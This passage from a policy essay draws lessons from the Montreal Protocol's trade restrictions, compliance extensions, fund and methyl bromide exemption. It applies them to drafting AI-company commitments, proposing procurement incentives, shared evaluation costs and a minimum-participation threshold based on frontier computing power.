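The Montreal Protocol forbids reservations and still has 198 parties. But it also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries extra time to comply and set up a fund to help them. Fewer countries might have joined without these measures.

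The methyl bromide exemption may have helped too. Congress had already postponed the American end date once to protect growers, and it could have done so again if the treaty had allowed no exceptions in 2005. An exemption that started too large but had to be justified every year protected the ozone layer more than a total ban that the largest user ignored would have. This supports having an exemption, but not allowing new production while large stocks remained.

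Drafters of AI commitments can likewise make joining more attractive without loosening the terms. A government could buy AI systems only from companies that accept the redrafted clause, or pay part of smaller companies' evaluation costs. A minimum participation rule would ease companies' fear of being the only one to slow down. If the clause did not take effect until it had been signed by companies with three-quarters of the computing power used for frontier training, an early signatory would not have to hold back while most of its rivals went ahead.
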